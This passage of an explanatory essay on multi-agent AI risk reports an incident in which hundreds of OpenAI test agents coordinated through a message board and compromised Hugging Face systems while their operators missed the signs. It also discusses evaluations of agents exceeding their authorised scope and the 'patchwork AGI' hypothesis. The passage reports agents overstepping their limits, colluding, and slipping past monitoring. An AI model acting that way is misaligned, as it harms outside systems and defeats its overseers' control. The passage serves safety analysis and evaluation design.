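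The evidence on detection mostly supports Karnofsky. So many agents were bound to attract attention, and their activity triggered an alert on 27 June and overloaded a shared service on 4 July. OpenAI's staff investigated both times, but after the first alert they advised that the test could continue. Those in charge of incident response did not realize that agents were communicating, and the tests resumed on 7 July after a short pause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until a week later.

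The attack had already begun to fade by then, because many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. The group therefore lost most of its strength without anyone having to defeat it. In Karnofsky's scenario, the copies would first have secured computers that their owner could not switch off.

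One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one. OpenAI is more reassuring about its released products. In its later tests, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they had its production instructions and software.

### Testing one copy or testing a team

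Developers commonly decide which safeguards a model needs by testing whether it has reached a certain level of dangerous ability. OpenAI (2026), for example, classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A test that uses only single instances can underestimate what many copies could do.

Suppose one copy of a model completes a dangerous task once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator who runs it 20 times will see no success 98% of the time, and may conclude that the model cannot do the task. Someone who runs 10,000 copies and can recognise success will almost certainly get one. The gap between what the evaluator sees and what many copies can do is wider when the copies can share their progress, because a team can meet deadlines that a single agent would almost always miss.

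A test of one copy can also miss dangerous behaviour. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model will exceed its authorised scope when its task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but such a test could still miss a rare behaviour. If one copy in 10,000 would exceed its scope, 300 trials would probably show no cases, while a launch of 30,000 copies would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

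In July, one agent's message was enough to start the main board, and hundreds of others followed. An agent that would never start an attack on its own may join one that its peers have started. Evaluators could measure this by placing an agent among others that are already misbehaving.

Some tests published in 2026 go beyond a single ordinary instance. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports how teams of up to 100 agents performed. Agent Phenomenology, a website about AI agents, reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Pro separately from GPT-5.5 because running more computation in parallel "could materially impact relevant risks". Parallel computation within one product is different from hundreds of agents that exchange messages, and a good result in one setting does not guarantee one in the other.

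It would help if developers stated the largest team of agents they had tested, its total token budget and how fast its performance was rising when they stopped. They can't test every size, since a team of 10,000 is very expensive to run. But a developer that has tested teams of up to 100 could limit how many agents one customer can run together, or watch for accounts that appear to be working as one team. Neither measure would work for models whose weights anyone can download.

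### Could general intelligence first appear across many agents?

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent by itself. They call this a patchwork AGI. In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report. One agent finds news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends with code, and a coordinator combines the results.

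They think economics favours this outcome, because a leading model costs too much for most tasks and businesses will often choose cheaper specialists. Shared communication standards would then let agents find and hire each other. General ability might build up slowly, or appear suddenly when somebody introduces a better program for dividing work among existing agents. Developers' tests would not have detected it in advance, because no developer would have trained a new model. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) builds on this idea and identifies the same gap between checking each agent and ensuring that the whole system is safe.

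Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve tasks across many fields that none of their members can solve alone, and for stable groups of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. To reduce the risk, they propose combining well-designed markets for agents, safety requirements for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The markets would run in a controlled environment, separate from the open internet, and people would check outputs before they affected anything outside. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper by Tomašev and others, develops the idea of a separate agent economy and considers how much should be able to pass through its boundary.

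The hypothesis has weaknesses, some of which its proposers acknowledge. A patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival. If people supply the missing skills, the idea also becomes almost trivial, since people and AI together can already do most things. The financial example is less convincing than it looks, because the agents differ mainly in their tools, and a single agent with all the tools might write the report. In that case the network would have saved money or time without adding an ability.

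Single models have also improved quickly since the paper appeared. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. By spring 2026, METR estimated that figure at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview. Stronger models have tended to gain less from teamwork, so one model might reach general intelligence before any network of weaker ones does. If so, the economic argument would still explain why businesses use many cheap agents, but not why general intelligence should appear first in a network of them.

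The Hugging Face incident supports the safety part of the hypothesis. The agents formed an unplanned group even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and they did things that tests of single agents would probably not have revealed. However, almost all of them were copies of one model rather than a patchwork of specialists.

The agents' behaviour also raises a problem for safeguards that rely on markets. Prices, fines and reputations influence agents that care about their own results, but METR found very little trade on the message board and no clear free-riding. Agents gave away discoveries that did not help their own tasks, and some accepted failure in order to help the group. A penalty might not deter such an agent. Penalties on the company that runs the agents could still work, because the company would have a reason to watch the whole group.
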